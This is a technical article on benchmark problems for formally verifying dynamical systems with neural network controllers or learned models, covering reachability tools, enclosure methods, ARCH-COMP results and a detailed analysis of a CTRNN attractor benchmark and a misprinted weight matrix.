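# Benchmarks for verification tools on dynamical systems that contain neural networks

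## Background: dynamical systems with neural networks and the tools that verify them

A dynamical system, such as a swinging pendulum or a car following another car, is one whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. Verification tools are programs that try to prove that the system stays safe or reaches a goal in every behaviour the rule permits, from every starting state in a given set. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built several such tools for systems that contain a neural network, and they compare them on shared test problems, called benchmarks. Each benchmark problem supplies the system's equations, the trained network and a specification, which consists of the starting set, the time horizon and the property to prove.

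Engineers mostly check such systems by simulation. Simulation finds faults, but it cannot cover every scenario and so gives no guarantee, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. The lack of a guarantee matters more when the controller is learned. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that neural network controllers are hard to interpret, do poorly in situations unlike their training data and can fail when an adversary alters their inputs.

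### Two places for a network

In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, x' = f(x). The state x is a list of n real numbers, x' is its rate of change, and f gives that rate for each state. For a pendulum, n is 2, because the angle and angular velocity together determine how it moves next. The physical system that the equation describes is called the plant. Many plants also take an outside input u, such as a motor torque, and the equation becomes x' = f(x, u).

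A feedforward neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear activation function to every entry. Examples of activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function, and it can appear in the differential equation in two ways.

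When the network is a controller, it computes the input u from the state x, so that x' = f(x, u) with u = network(x). Control engineers call this a closed loop because the state determines the input and the input in turn changes the state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise control problem in which the network receives the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and a few related quantities, and outputs an acceleration command. A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals, every 0.1 s in the cruise control problem, and holds its output constant in between, which engineers call sample-and-hold.

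As a learned model, the network takes the place of f itself, so that x' = network(x). Someone records the motion of a plant, trains a network to reproduce it and then analyses the network instead of the plant. The result is an identified system. A differential equation with a neural network as its right-hand side is a neural ODE, and one kind of neural ODE is the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), in which the neurons have states of their own that evolve in time. In a plain form its equation is

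x' = −x/τ + W tanh(x) + I(t).

Without input, each neuron's state decays towards zero at a speed that depends on the time constant τ. The weight matrix W feeds the neurons' outputs back into one another, and I(t) is an external signal. Learned models can also be in discrete time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the next state is the present state plus 0.1 times the output of a network. In all these cases, the tool proves properties of the network's equation. Whether those properties also hold for the plant depends on how closely the equation matches the plant, which the tool does not check.

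### How this differs from verifying a network alone

Much of the work on neural network verification leaves out the plant. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, tests tools on networks alone. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a test instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical instance involves no behavior over time. The tool must determine whether any change below a certain size to one image of a handwritten digit can alter the network's classification of it.

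In a closed loop, a neural network's commands affect the states in which it later has to act. Suppose a tool has proved that a braking controller commands hard braking whenever the gap to the next car is under 20 m. Whether the car stops in time still depends on its speed when the gap shrinks to 20 m, and that speed results from all the network's earlier commands. The proof about the network is useful, but it doesn't establish that the car will stop in time.

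Verifiers for networks alone are also more advanced than closed-loop tools. They run in parallel on graphics processors and can handle large networks. According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the best closed-loop tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. The benchmark controllers are correspondingly small. Sasaki and colleagues report that none in their twelve problems has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

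### Reachable sets and enclosures

Closed-loop verification centers on the reachable set. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can reach at that time from any state in the starting set, under any admissible disturbance. The reachable set over a period from 0 to T is the union of these sets for all times in the period. If this union contains no unsafe state, the system is safe up to time T.

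There is no general way to compute this set exactly. Althoff and colleagues note that for many types of system, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case in a finite number of steps. Verifying a ReLU network alone is NP-complete, so it can take very long in the worst case, but the computation does end.

Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually larger than it. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, a tool must show that the whole enclosure lies inside the goal region at the required time.

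A tool is sound if it never reports "verified" for a property that is false. A tool is guaranteed to be sound if it encloses every possible state at every step, accounting for rounding errors. Tightness is a separate quality that describes how little the enclosure exceeds the true reachable set. A tool that always returned the entire state space would be sound, but its enclosure would be too loose to be useful.

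### How a reachability tool works

Like an ordinary numerical solver, the tools considered here work forward in small steps of time, but they move a set of points instead of a single point. For a plant with a sample-and-hold controller, one control period goes roughly as follows.

1. Take the current enclosure of the state. At time zero this is the starting set.
2. Compute an enclosure of everything the network can output for states in that set.
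3. Enclose the plant's motion until the next reading of the state, in one or more short steps, with the input constant in time and anywhere in the output enclosure.
4. Compare the result with the property, simplify its description if it has grown too long, and return to step 1.

Step 3 involves a circular dependency. To bound how far the plant moves during a short time step, the tool needs a bound on the plant's speed, which depends on where the plant goes during that step. Solvers therefore start with a guess. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) describes the usual scheme. The solver proposes a step length h and a rough set F, then tests whether every trajectory must remain in F for time h. If the test fails, it halves h and tries again. Once it has a valid F, it expands the solution as a Taylor series in time and bounds the remaining error term over F to get a much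 tighter enclosure of the states at the end of the step.

For an identified system, step 2 is unnecessary, and step 3 treats the network's equation like any other nonlinear differential equation. CTRNNs therefore seemed a natural target for tools that already existed in 2018, but the two tools tried that year could not handle them.

One problem in the 2026 competition, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has a control period of 0.02 s and a horizon of 10 s, so the loop runs 500 times. Each round starts from the enclosure that the previous round produced, including its excess. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on the problem because of this frequent interaction.

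### Set representations and the tools that use them

How tight an enclosure stays depends to a large extent on the shapes that a tool can store.

An interval enclosure, or box, holds a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Boxes take little computation, but they cannot represent any relation between coordinates. A zonotope with centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, gₚ is the set of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ with every factor αᵢ between −1 and 1. In the plane it is a polygon symmetric about its centre. Applying a linear map to the centre and the generators gives the exact image of the zonotope.

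Boxes and zonotopes are convex, meaning that they contain the line segment between any two of their points, but the reachable sets of nonlinear systems often are not. Zhang and Yap reproduce a classical example, x' = 0, y' = x², with the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) as the starting set. After one unit of time, the segment has become the arc of the parabola y = x² from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). Any convex enclosure, however precisely computed, must contain both ends of this arc and therefore their midpoint (0, 1), which is about 0.62 away from the nearest reachable state, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences.

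Polynomial zonotopes do remove it. They extend zonotopes by allowing the factors to be raised to powers and multiplied together, so they can represent the parabola segment (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, exactly. A Taylor model achieves much the same with a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

Linear bound propagation, the standard method for networks, computes two linear functions of the network's input that the output always lies between. Li and colleagues explain the method with the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3. When x is between 0 and 1, the quantity inside the ReLU is between −1 and 1, and over that range ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 for z puts the whole function between 3 and x + 3. At x = 0.5 the true value is 3 and the upper bound is 3.5, so the bound is valid but loose. If it is too loose,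 the verifier splits the range of x and bounds each part separately, which is called branch and bound.

Linear bounds have another advantage in a closed loop because they preserve how the network's output depends on the state. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x, and the next state is x + u. The next state is then always 0. A tool that stores only the ranges of x and u, both −1 to 1, can only bound the next state between −2 and 2, a range twice as wide as the one it started with. Most of the design effort in this field goes into preserving this dependence without too much computation.

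The four tools in the 2026 competition for controlled systems use different verification methods, which the table summarizes from the descriptions in Sasaki and colleagues.

| Tool | Enclosing the network's output | Enclosing the plant's motion |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | the same family of sets, in its own methods for linear and nonlinear plants |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
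| CROWN-Reach | linear bound propagation | Taylor models, from the library Flow* |
| immrax | linear bound propagation | intervals, or polytopes around a central trajectory |

Flow* by itself handles differential equations, and CROWN-Reach has used it to analyse the plant. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that took part in earlier editions, uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but add a constraint on the factors. Akinwande and colleagues see a trade-off in these designs. CORA describes the network and the plant in one language and can analyse them jointly, but this limits its analysis of the network to methods from control theory. CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the network with methods made for networks, which scale better, but they must then translate between two kinds of description. Other tools encode both halves as one optimisation problem with integer variables, which also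 allows joint analysis but does not scale to large networks.

### Why enclosures grow

Some of the excess in an enclosure would arise even in a linear system with no neural network. Zhang and Yap illustrate this with an example due to Ramon Moore, x' = y, y' = −x, whose trajectories are circles around the origin. If the starting set is a square of width 0.1 centred at (1, 0), the true reachable set at any later time is that square rotated about the origin, with its size unchanged.

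Now suppose a tool stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. After an eighth of a turn the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it has width 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The tool must treat every point of that box as a possible state. After another eighth of a turn it puts a box around the rotated box, and the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight such steps, a full revolution, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box has width 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6 and 256 times the square's area. An obstacle at (1.5, 0) would now lie inside the computed box, although no trajectory gets further than about 1.05 from the origin.

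This is the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it in Moore's example because rotating the generators rotates the set exactly. In a related comparison, Zhang and Yap covered the rotating square with small boxes to a fixed accuracy of 0.02. They needed more and more boxes over time when the internal computation re-boxed the set after every step. When the computation tracked the set's orientation, 85 boxes sufficed at each of the nine times they checked.

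Zonotopes can still suffer from wrapping, however. Each step adds generators to account for disturbances and errors, and the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps. To limit this, tools replace many generators with a few that enclose them, often a box, which reintroduces wrapping. *RAZeR* (2026), a paper on better reduction methods, illustrates how the enclosure grows when a tool reduces too aggressively after each step. Althoff and colleagues point out that shorter time steps make the enclosure tighter if the tool does no reduction, but not necessarily if it does. This is presumably because more steps also mean more wrapping. For linear systems, wrapping can be eliminated by reordering the computation, but this doesn't work with a neural network in the loop because the system is no longer linear.

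The remaining options are to choose better shapes or smaller sets. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, report that their representation reduces wrapping substantially on nonlinear systems. Splitting the starting set into pieces and running each one separately also helps, since small sets bend and stretch less. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the dimension. Halving a starting set along each of six uncertain coordinates gives 64 runs.

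### The three verdicts

An instance consists of one system, one network and one specification, and a tool answers it with "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Verified" means that the enclosure satisfies the specification, and therefore that every trajectory does. "Falsified" means that the tool has found a trajectory that violates the specification. An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe region does not prove a violation, because the system may be unable to reach any of the states in the overlap. CORA, for instance, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because simulation has numerical errors.

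A tool returns "unknown" in all other cases, when its enclosure is too large to prove the property and it has no violating trajectory to show. The system may be safe, or it may have a rare failure that the simulations missed. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor that had to climb to a set altitude and stay there, while CORA verified the same instance. JuliaReach's enclosure was not tight enough to prove the property, and any "unknown" result likewise reflects the tool's enclosure rather than the system's safety.

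An "unknown" is therefore a far smaller fault in a tool than a wrong "verified", and VNN-COMP's scoring reflects this. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect answer incurs a 150-point penalty.

### Who compares the tools

Most comparisons of verification tools for systems that evolve in time happen around the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), which met for the thirteenth time in 2026. (A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns on the heating.) The workshop publishes benchmark proposals and runs a yearly competition, ARCH-COMP. The abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) show that the competition has separate categories for linear dynamics, nonlinear dynamics, and tools that only search for violations, among others.

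Musau and Johnson (2018) introduced neural networks to the workshop with *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, which offered two identified systems: a CTRNN that imitates a fixed-point attractor and another that imitates a forced damped pendulum. They wrote that they knew of no verification method for recurrent networks. The following year, ARCH-COMP opened a category for controlled systems, Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS). The category has run every year since, and its eighth edition, in 2026, applied four tools to twelve problems.

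AINNCS and VNN-COMP share some participants. CORA entered both in 2026, and CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP that year. The two events cover different subjects, and VNN-COMP ranks its entrants, whereas ARCH-COMP is billed as a friendly competition and does not. Sasaki and colleagues caution that the participants had to compromise on which problems to include, and that the selection may suit some tools better than others. This caution applies to any comparison of this kind.

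## Deciding what a benchmark problem should test

Fehnker and Ivančić (2004), in *Benchmarks for hybrid systems verification*, found that the examples then in the literature were of little use for comparing tools. Most were small and illustrated a new method, while the rest were case studies meant to show that a method could handle a real application. Each case study required a lot of domain knowledge and produced a single result, which other groups could hardly compare with anything and needed a lot of time to reproduce. Fehnker and Ivančić offered three problems that have a simple structure and favour no particular method. Users can scale each problem up to any complexity and add features known to cause trouble.

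### Six tests for a proposed problem

Later practice adds to this advice, and most of it comes down to six questions that a proposer can ask about a candidate problem.

1. Does anyone know the true answer, or have a way to check it?
2. Can one parameter make the problem harder, such as the dimension, the size of the starting set, the time horizon or the number of neurons?
3. Do some current tools solve it while others fail?
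4. Does it contain a single source of difficulty, so that a failure has one likely explanation?
5. Does it resemble a system that someone cares about?
6. Does its complete statement fit on a page?

Few benchmark problems have known answers, because nonlinear systems rarely have exact solutions. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) proposes a problem because it is an exception. Two cars drive at the same constant speed and have a limited turning rate. One tries to come within a fixed distance of the other, which tries to escape. The task is to find every relative position from which the pursuer can succeed whatever the other car does. Explicit formulas give points on the boundary of this set, except for certain points where two parts of the surface meet, which require a numerical equation solver. A developer can compare a tool's output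 with as many boundary points as needed. The problem is still hard, since the set is not convex and its surface has sharp edges.

Where no formula exists, a pair of problems can put a limit on a tool's error. Abate, Althoff and colleagues call these bracket instances in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. The proposer takes a system that satisfies its specification, then slightly changes either the system or the specification so that the specification no longer holds. If a tool answers both versions correctly with the same settings, its error must be smaller than the gap between them. A spacecraft docking problem in ARCH-COMP could be made into such a pair. Its original specification limited the approach speed to 0.05 m/s, but a counterexample shows that the spacecraft can exceed this. The competition therefore uses 0.055 m/s, and three tools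 completed that version in 2026, as Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) record in the competition's report on nonlinear dynamics. Adding a second instance with the old limit would show whether a tool can distinguish between limits that differ by 10%.

A difficulty parameter is easy to add when a model consists of repeated parts. One proposal among the abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH16* models heart tissue as an n-by-n grid of cells, and the user chooses n. The 2018 attractor and pendulum problems can be enlarged by adding neurons, but Musau and Johnson point out that changing a network's size means retraining it. The larger network then has both more weights and different ones, and either change may make it harder to verify. Enlarging the starting set or the time horizon doesn't change the network.

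The competition's categories differ on how much problems should distinguish between tools. According to Abate and colleagues, the organisers of the category for linear systems have removed easy problems, such as a building model with 48 state variables, and added problems with up to a million. In the nonlinear category, problems are chosen so that as many tools as possible can return an answer, and they are made harder or easier as the tools change. In 2026 its participants wrote that they want all tools to be able to solve all problems. If they succeed, the tools can be compared only on computation time and tightness, because their verdicts will be the same.

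Ahead of the first competition in 2017, Xin Chen suggested in a forum post, *New Benckmarks*, that problems taken from the wider literature should come from papers by people other than the competing tools' authors. Chen also asked for several difficulty levels, with no trivial ones, and for an explanation of where and why existing techniques struggle. In another organising post, *ARCH-Comp Problem instance collection*, Stefan Schupp asked for concrete, unambiguous instances and allowed each participant at most two per category. The cap limits any one group's influence, but participants still create and select the instances themselves, so the conflict of interest remains.

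### Ten problems from numerical analysis

One way around that conflict is to borrow problems from another field. Tran, Nguyen and Johnson (2015), in *Benchmark*, took ten from a test set published at the University of Bari for programs that solve differential equations numerically. Such test sets had given numerical analysts a common standard for comparing solvers, and Tran and colleagues hoped they would do the same for reachability analysis. They believed that most of the ten problems were new to verification. The problems have between 2 and 28 variables. Five come from chemistry, three from electronics, one from environmental science and one from celestial mechanics.

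All ten problems are nonlinear, and most are highly stiff. A stiff system combines very fast and very slow processes, so a solver may need short steps to follow the fast ones and a long horizon to cover the slow ones. Two also contain algebraic constraints, which are equations without rates of change. In a chemical process from the company Akzo Nobel, five concentrations follow differential equations, while the sixth must satisfy x₆ = Kₛx₁x₄ at every moment. Flow* and dReach, the two verification tools in the study, require a rate of change for every variable, so Tran and colleagues differentiated the constraint to get x₆' = Kₛ(x₁x₄' + x₄x₁'). This was simple here, but they warn that it does not work for nonlinear constraints in general.

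In each problem, the tool must check whether the system, starting from a single state, reaches a small box around the final state computed by a numerical solver. Both tools could load all ten models and begin the analysis. Both showed that the Akzo Nobel system reaches the box after 180 time units, but some of the other analyses did not finish. Two problems were so stiff that even an ordinary simulation could not cover the full horizon. Tran and colleagues list limited computing power and memory, stiffness, long horizons and poorly chosen tool settings as possible causes of the unfinished analyses, but they could not say which applied in each case.

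The problems in the set are therefore realistic and varied, but they don't isolate individual difficulties well. The single starting state is another weakness, because an ordinary solver can compute the trajectory from one state without a reachability tool.

### The nonlinear category in 2026

One of the ten, Robertson's chemical reaction, is still in use as one of the seven problems in ARCH-COMP's category for nonlinear dynamics, none of which contains a neural network. Six tools took part in 2026. CORA, JuliaReach, Ariadne and DynIbex compute enclosures. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover that derives properties symbolically. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function of the state with a level set that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and that no trajectory can cross.

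| Problem | State variables | Main difficulty | Tools that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson reaction | 3 | stiffness | all except PRoTECT |
| Laub-Loomis enzyme model | 7 | size of the starting set | all except KeYmaera X |
| Coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 5 | strong nonlinearity, uncertain coupling | CORA, JuliaReach, PRoTECT, DynIbex in part |
| Lotka-Volterra predators and prey | 2 | trajectories that graze a switching boundary | CORA, JuliaReach, Ariadne, DynIbex |
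| Spacecraft docking | 4 | switching at an uncertain time | CORA, JuliaReach, DynIbex |
| Car in traffic | 10 | disturbances and measurement errors | CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach in part |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic | algebraic constraints | CORA |

Only CORA completed all seven problems, and no problem was solved by every tool. Some entries need qualification. For the oscillators, DynIbex examined only slices of the starting set in which one quantity was at an extreme value. For the car, the specification lets the disturbances vary arbitrarily over time, but JuliaReach supports only constant ones. JuliaReach took 32 s and CORA took 152 s, but JuliaReach was therefore solving an easier problem.

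Robertson's reaction shows how much a known answer is worth. Its three concentrations obey

x' = −αx + βyz, y' = αx − βyz − γy², z' = γy².

The right-hand sides of the equations add to zero, so x + y + z keeps its initial value of 1, and any width in a tool's enclosure of the sum is error from the tool. Since 2025 the competition has required this width to be below 10⁻⁵ at time 40, so that computation times can be compared. On the stiffest version, with α = 0.4 and γ = 10⁷, the four enclosure tools took between 217 s (JuliaReach) and 6,432 s (DynIbex).

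KeYmaera X needed 0.2 s. It proved algebraically, for all parameter values at once, that the sum is constant, and the proof did not depend on stiffness. The constant sum makes the answer checkable, but it also lets a tool avoid the stiffness that the problem is meant to test. Run time also depends on how a tool is tuned. JuliaReach had taken 3,810 s in the previous edition, according to Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Its developers then looked for better settings and now switch them partway through the run.

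The Laub-Loomis model best illustrates the use of a difficulty parameter, W. Its starting set is a box that extends a distance W to either side of a central state in each of seven coordinates. With W = 0.01, the four enclosure tools produced similar final bounds on the fourth variable, between 0.003 and 0.01 wide. With W = 0.1, the widths ranged from 0.031 for JuliaReach to 2.07 for DynIbex. DynIbex had to split the box 64 times, and its computation time rose from 12 s to 1,820 s, while JuliaReach took about a second in both cases. A benchmark with only the smallest box would have shown almost none of these differences.

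In the predator-prey problem, the system switches mode whenever it enters or leaves a circle of radius 0.161. The organisers placed the starting set so that some trajectories enter the circle once and others, which just graze it on the far side, enter it twice. A tool has to track the two cases separately. The model has two variables and two equations, so a reader can draw it on paper.

Five tools failed on the power grid, for several reasons. JuliaReach has no method for algebraic constraints, and Ariadne accepts them only in a solved form. DynIbex can handle them, but the high dimension limited it to 0.5 s of the 5 s horizon. The dimension was also a problem for KeYmaera X. The result "CORA only" therefore mixes missing features with poor scalability. A smaller grid model with the same kind of constraint would separate the two.

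### Small and transparent, or large and realistic

Checkability, isolation and brevity favour small problems, whereas realism usually favours large ones. CPS-VO's *Benchmarks*, the archive of ARCH proposals, contains both. It includes chains of integrators, which are an artificial family made for studying scalability, and the automated ground-collision avoidance of an F-16 fighter.

Small problems are useful mostly because a developer can find out why a tool fails on them. Abate and colleagues note that even a toy problem such as a bouncing ball can show experts how the approximation error grows with each bounce. A short problem statement is also harder to misread, but it can still be ambiguous. The oscillator problem declares "y₁,₂ ≥ 2.75" unsafe, which could mean that the system is unsafe when either velocity reaches the limit or only when both do. KeYmaera X's formal version uses the second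 reading, which makes the property easier to prove.

However, success on small problems may not carry over to larger ones, and engineers want to know how tools perform on systems like their own. Abate and colleagues regard industrial problems as the decisive test of whether a tool is useful in practice. They concede that such problems are hard to obtain, can be biased towards certain classes, and tend to be either far too hard or too easy to compare tools effectively.

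The traffic problem, which comes from a collection of road scenarios for automated driving, partly supports this. Three of the six tools have no result on it, for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of their enclosures. Ariadne could not represent a control input that changes in steps, PRoTECT accepts only polynomial equations, and KeYmaera X had a bug introduced when its developers moved it to a new version of its programming language. A car maker does need these features, but could have learned which tools have them from a list of supported features.

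For a kind of system that no tool can yet handle, a small problem is the better first choice. Musau and Johnson's networks have five neurons each and imitate plants with simple, known equations, yet both tools they tried failed. The tools would have failed on a realistic network too, and there would have been more possible causes to investigate. Once several tools succeed, there is more reason to choose larger problems, which are most informative if the proposer also supplies a reduced version. *A benchmark suite for hybrid systems reachability analysis* (Chen, Schupp and colleagues, 2015) classifies its models to help users find the right one for a given purpose or tool.

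### The form of an ARCH proposal

The ARCH workshop has dropped tractability from its criteria for benchmarks. Its *Call for Submissions* for the first meeting, in 2014, listed relevance, clarity, tractability and verification advantages as the criteria for judging benchmarks. A tractable problem was roughly within the scope of known methods and allowed a study of scalability. The 2023 call no longer lists tractability, and neither does the call for the 2027 meeting, ARCH's *14th Int. Workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. Both state that a proposer need not show that the problem has a solution, provided the description is detailed enough for somebody else to attempt it. Proposers can therefore submit problems that current tools cannot solve, although the right answer may then be unknown.

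"Verification advantages" is a useful addition to the six tests. A problem passes if verification can establish something about the system that simulation or another approach could not easily show. The ten problems of 2015 seem weak on this test because each has a single starting state.

A benchmark proposal is ideally three to eight pages long. Musau and Johnson's paper follows the usual order. It starts with "Context and Origins", which covers the problem's source and importance, followed by the mathematical model and its parameters, simulations, observations on what makes the problem hard, and an outlook with suggested extensions. Under ARCH's *Final Version Preparation Instructions*, a paper that introduces a new problem is a benchmark proposal even if it includes results, while a paper that presents new results on an existing problem is an experience report.

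Many proposals also carry a label below the abstract that gives the problem's category, academic or industrial, and its difficulty in the authors' own words. Musau and Johnson wrote "Academic" and "High", while Tran and colleagues wrote "low through challenge" for their mixed set. The calls define no scale for difficulty. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015) rated their generator of tank-network problems "high" in a January draft and "medium" in the published paper, though the two abstracts are almost identical. A better guide to a problem's difficulty is which tools have solved it, and at what parameter values.

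## Building a benchmark from a learned fixed-point attractor

A fixed-point attractor is a state of rest that a system approaches from all nearby states. Musau and Johnson built the first of their two problems on one of the simplest examples, a plant with two variables that decay to zero independently of each other:

q₁' = −0.2q₁, q₂' = −0.3q₂.

This plant has the exact solution q₁(t) = q₁(0)e^(−0.2t) and q₂(t) = q₂(0)e^(−0.3t), so analyzing it doesn't require a verification tool. The plant is useful because it provides an exact answer to compare with a tool's output. If both variables start anywhere between −1 and 1, the reachable set at time t is a rectangle centered on the origin with half-widths e^(−0.2t) and e^(−0.3t), which are 0.135 and 0.050 at t = 10.

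The tools have to analyse a neural network trained to imitate the plant. The network's equation is nonlinear and has no closed-form solution, but its solutions should stay close to the plant's. If a tool can only prove that the first output lies between −0.5 and 0.5 at t = 10, roughly 70% of that range is overestimation.

### From the plant to five neurons

The network comes from Trischler and D'Eleuterio (2015), in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation*. They wanted recurrent networks that run in continuous time and reproduce a given dynamical system. Their method first trains an ordinary feedforward network on the plant's rates of change. For the attractor they took 250,000 sample points, computed the rates at each, and trained a network with three hidden neurons to output them. The trained network computes

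A tanh(Bq + θ),

where the 3-by-2 matrix B and the three biases θ feed the hidden neurons and the 2-by-3 matrix A combines their outputs. The method then rearranges the same numbers into a CTRNN, with no further training.

Written out for a single neuron i with state uᵢ, and with a bias θ for each neuron, the CTRNN equation is

uᵢ' = −uᵢ/τᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(uⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ(t).

Here wᵢⱼ is an entry of the weight matrix W and f is the activation function. The attractor network has no input, uses tanh for f, and has the same time constant τ for every neuron. Its biases enter only through the starting state. Two of its five neurons are outputs, with states y, and three are hidden, with states h:

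y' = −y/τ + A tanh(h)

h' = −h/τ + BA tanh(h).

To imitate the plant from a state q(0), the network must start with y = q(0) and h = Bq(0) + θ. Therefore, q(0) determines all five starting values.

The time constant τ is unusually large, at 10⁶. The term −u/τ normally makes a neuron's state fade, but here it removes only about 0.004% of the state in 40 s, so the decay towards the origin comes from the weights. Trischler and D'Eleuterio chose this value to be safe, since the theorem behind their method holds only if τ is large enough. They could usually lower it by several orders of magnitude with negligible loss of accuracy.

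That theorem, due to Funahashi and Nakamura, guarantees that a large enough network of this form can follow a smooth system over a finite time as closely as desired. It also gives an explicit bound on the gap between network and plant, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. For this plant over 40 s, it multiplies the training error by about a million because it allows for trajectories that separate exponentially, whereas the attractor's trajectories converge.

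Musau and Johnson therefore measured the fit by simulation. They ran the plant and the network for 20 s from 100 starting points in the square, and the largest distance between the two was 9.57 × 10⁻³. Their second problem, the pendulum network, comes from Delgado and colleagues, who trained it on time series of the pendulum's motion.

### Five variables on a two-dimensional surface

The starting condition ties the hidden states to the outputs, and the equations preserve this tie. Multiply the equation for y by B and subtract it from the equation for h. The tanh terms cancel, which leaves

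(h − By)' = −(h − By)/τ.

At the start h − By equals θ, so at any later time

h = By + θe^(−t/τ).

The biases have a combined length of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the quantity h − By changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in 40 s. Trischler and D'Eleuterio reach an approximate version of the same conclusion, with a discrepancy that grows in proportion to time and to 1/τ.

The network's state therefore stays, for practical purposes, on the plane h = By + θ, so the benchmark's motion is two-dimensional even though it has five variables. Substituting this into the equation for the outputs gives the feedforward network from the first stage of training, y' = A tanh(By + θ), up to terms of about 10⁻⁶.

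How a tool represents the starting set now matters a great deal. As q(0) ranges over the square, the network's starting state ranges over a flat parallelogram in five-dimensional space. A Taylor model or a zonotope with two generators can represent this parallelogram exactly, but the smallest box around it lets the three hidden states vary by ±1.32, ±0.31 and ±1.49, independently of the outputs.

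These extra states persist, whereas in many systems they would soon fade and do little harm. The hidden neurons drive the outputs but receive no signal back from them, so a state that starts off the plane stays off it by the same amount until t approaches τ, which is more than eleven days. If h − By has some other value d, the outputs settle where A tanh(By + d) = 0, a point that depends on d.

Starting states on the plane all converge to practically the same point, so their outputs end up with almost no spread. But for a whole box of half-width 0.01 around the origin in all five variables, the linearised equations give final outputs spread over about ±0.13 and ±0.14, more than ten times the initial spread. The effect is worse with the full-size box, where the first output at one corner starts at −1 and ends near −3.

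A tool that starts from a five-dimensional box, in which all five variables vary independently, is therefore solving a different problem, and the attractor property is false for that problem. The tool has to follow a set that expands in some directions, so it can't prove that the outputs converge to the origin, however tight its bounds are. The benchmark's proposer can prevent this by publishing the starting set as a parallelogram, or by including the two-variable equation alongside the five-variable one.

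### Checking the printed parameters

Near the origin, tanh(h) is close to h, so the outputs approximately follow y' = ABy. The eigenvalues of the 2-by-2 matrix AB are the growth rates along its eigenvectors. Both must be negative for the origin to be an attractor, and they should be near −0.2 and −0.3 for a good imitation of this plant.

The matrices that Musau and Johnson print give eigenvalues of +1.09 and −2.99, so the network has no attractor at the origin. Along one direction, its outputs double their distance from the origin about every 0.64 s until tanh saturates, and then keep drifting away.

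The printed B is wrong. Both papers give the same θ and the same A, whose rows are (−1.20327, −0.07202, −0.93635) and (1.18810, −1.50015, 0.93519), but five of the six entries of B differ.

| Row of B | Musau and Johnson | Trischler and D'Eleuterio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21464, −0.07202 | 1.21464, −0.10502 |
| 2 | 1.18810, −1.50015 | 0.12023, 0.19387 |
| 3 | 1.18810, −1.50015 | −1.36695, 0.12201 |

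The five entries of B that differ in the 2018 version all occur in A too, which suggests a copying mistake. With the original B, the eigenvalues are −0.190 and −0.302. The larger magnitude matches the spectral radius of W (its largest eigenvalue magnitude), which Trischler and D'Eleuterio report as 0.302 for the trained network. Musau and Johnson must have simulated with the correct matrix, because the network could not have stayed within 0.01 of the plant with the printed one.

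The training errors provide another check. Trischler and D'Eleuterio report a mean squared error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a maximum error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. The maximum is presumably squared too, since a maximum error cannot be smaller than the root mean square error, which is 0.0027. The original matrices support this. At the corner (1, −1), the network's rates are (−0.192, 0.295) and the plant's are (−0.2, 0.3), so the squared length of the difference is 8.9 × 10⁻⁵.

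The largest error in the rates is therefore about 0.0094, which gives a bound on the fit that the 100 simulations could not. Any two trajectories of the plant converge at a rate of at least 0.2 per second, while the network's error adds at most 0.0094 per second to the gap between network and plant. That gap can never exceed 0.0094/0.2 = 0.047, and at t = 10 it is at most 0.041.

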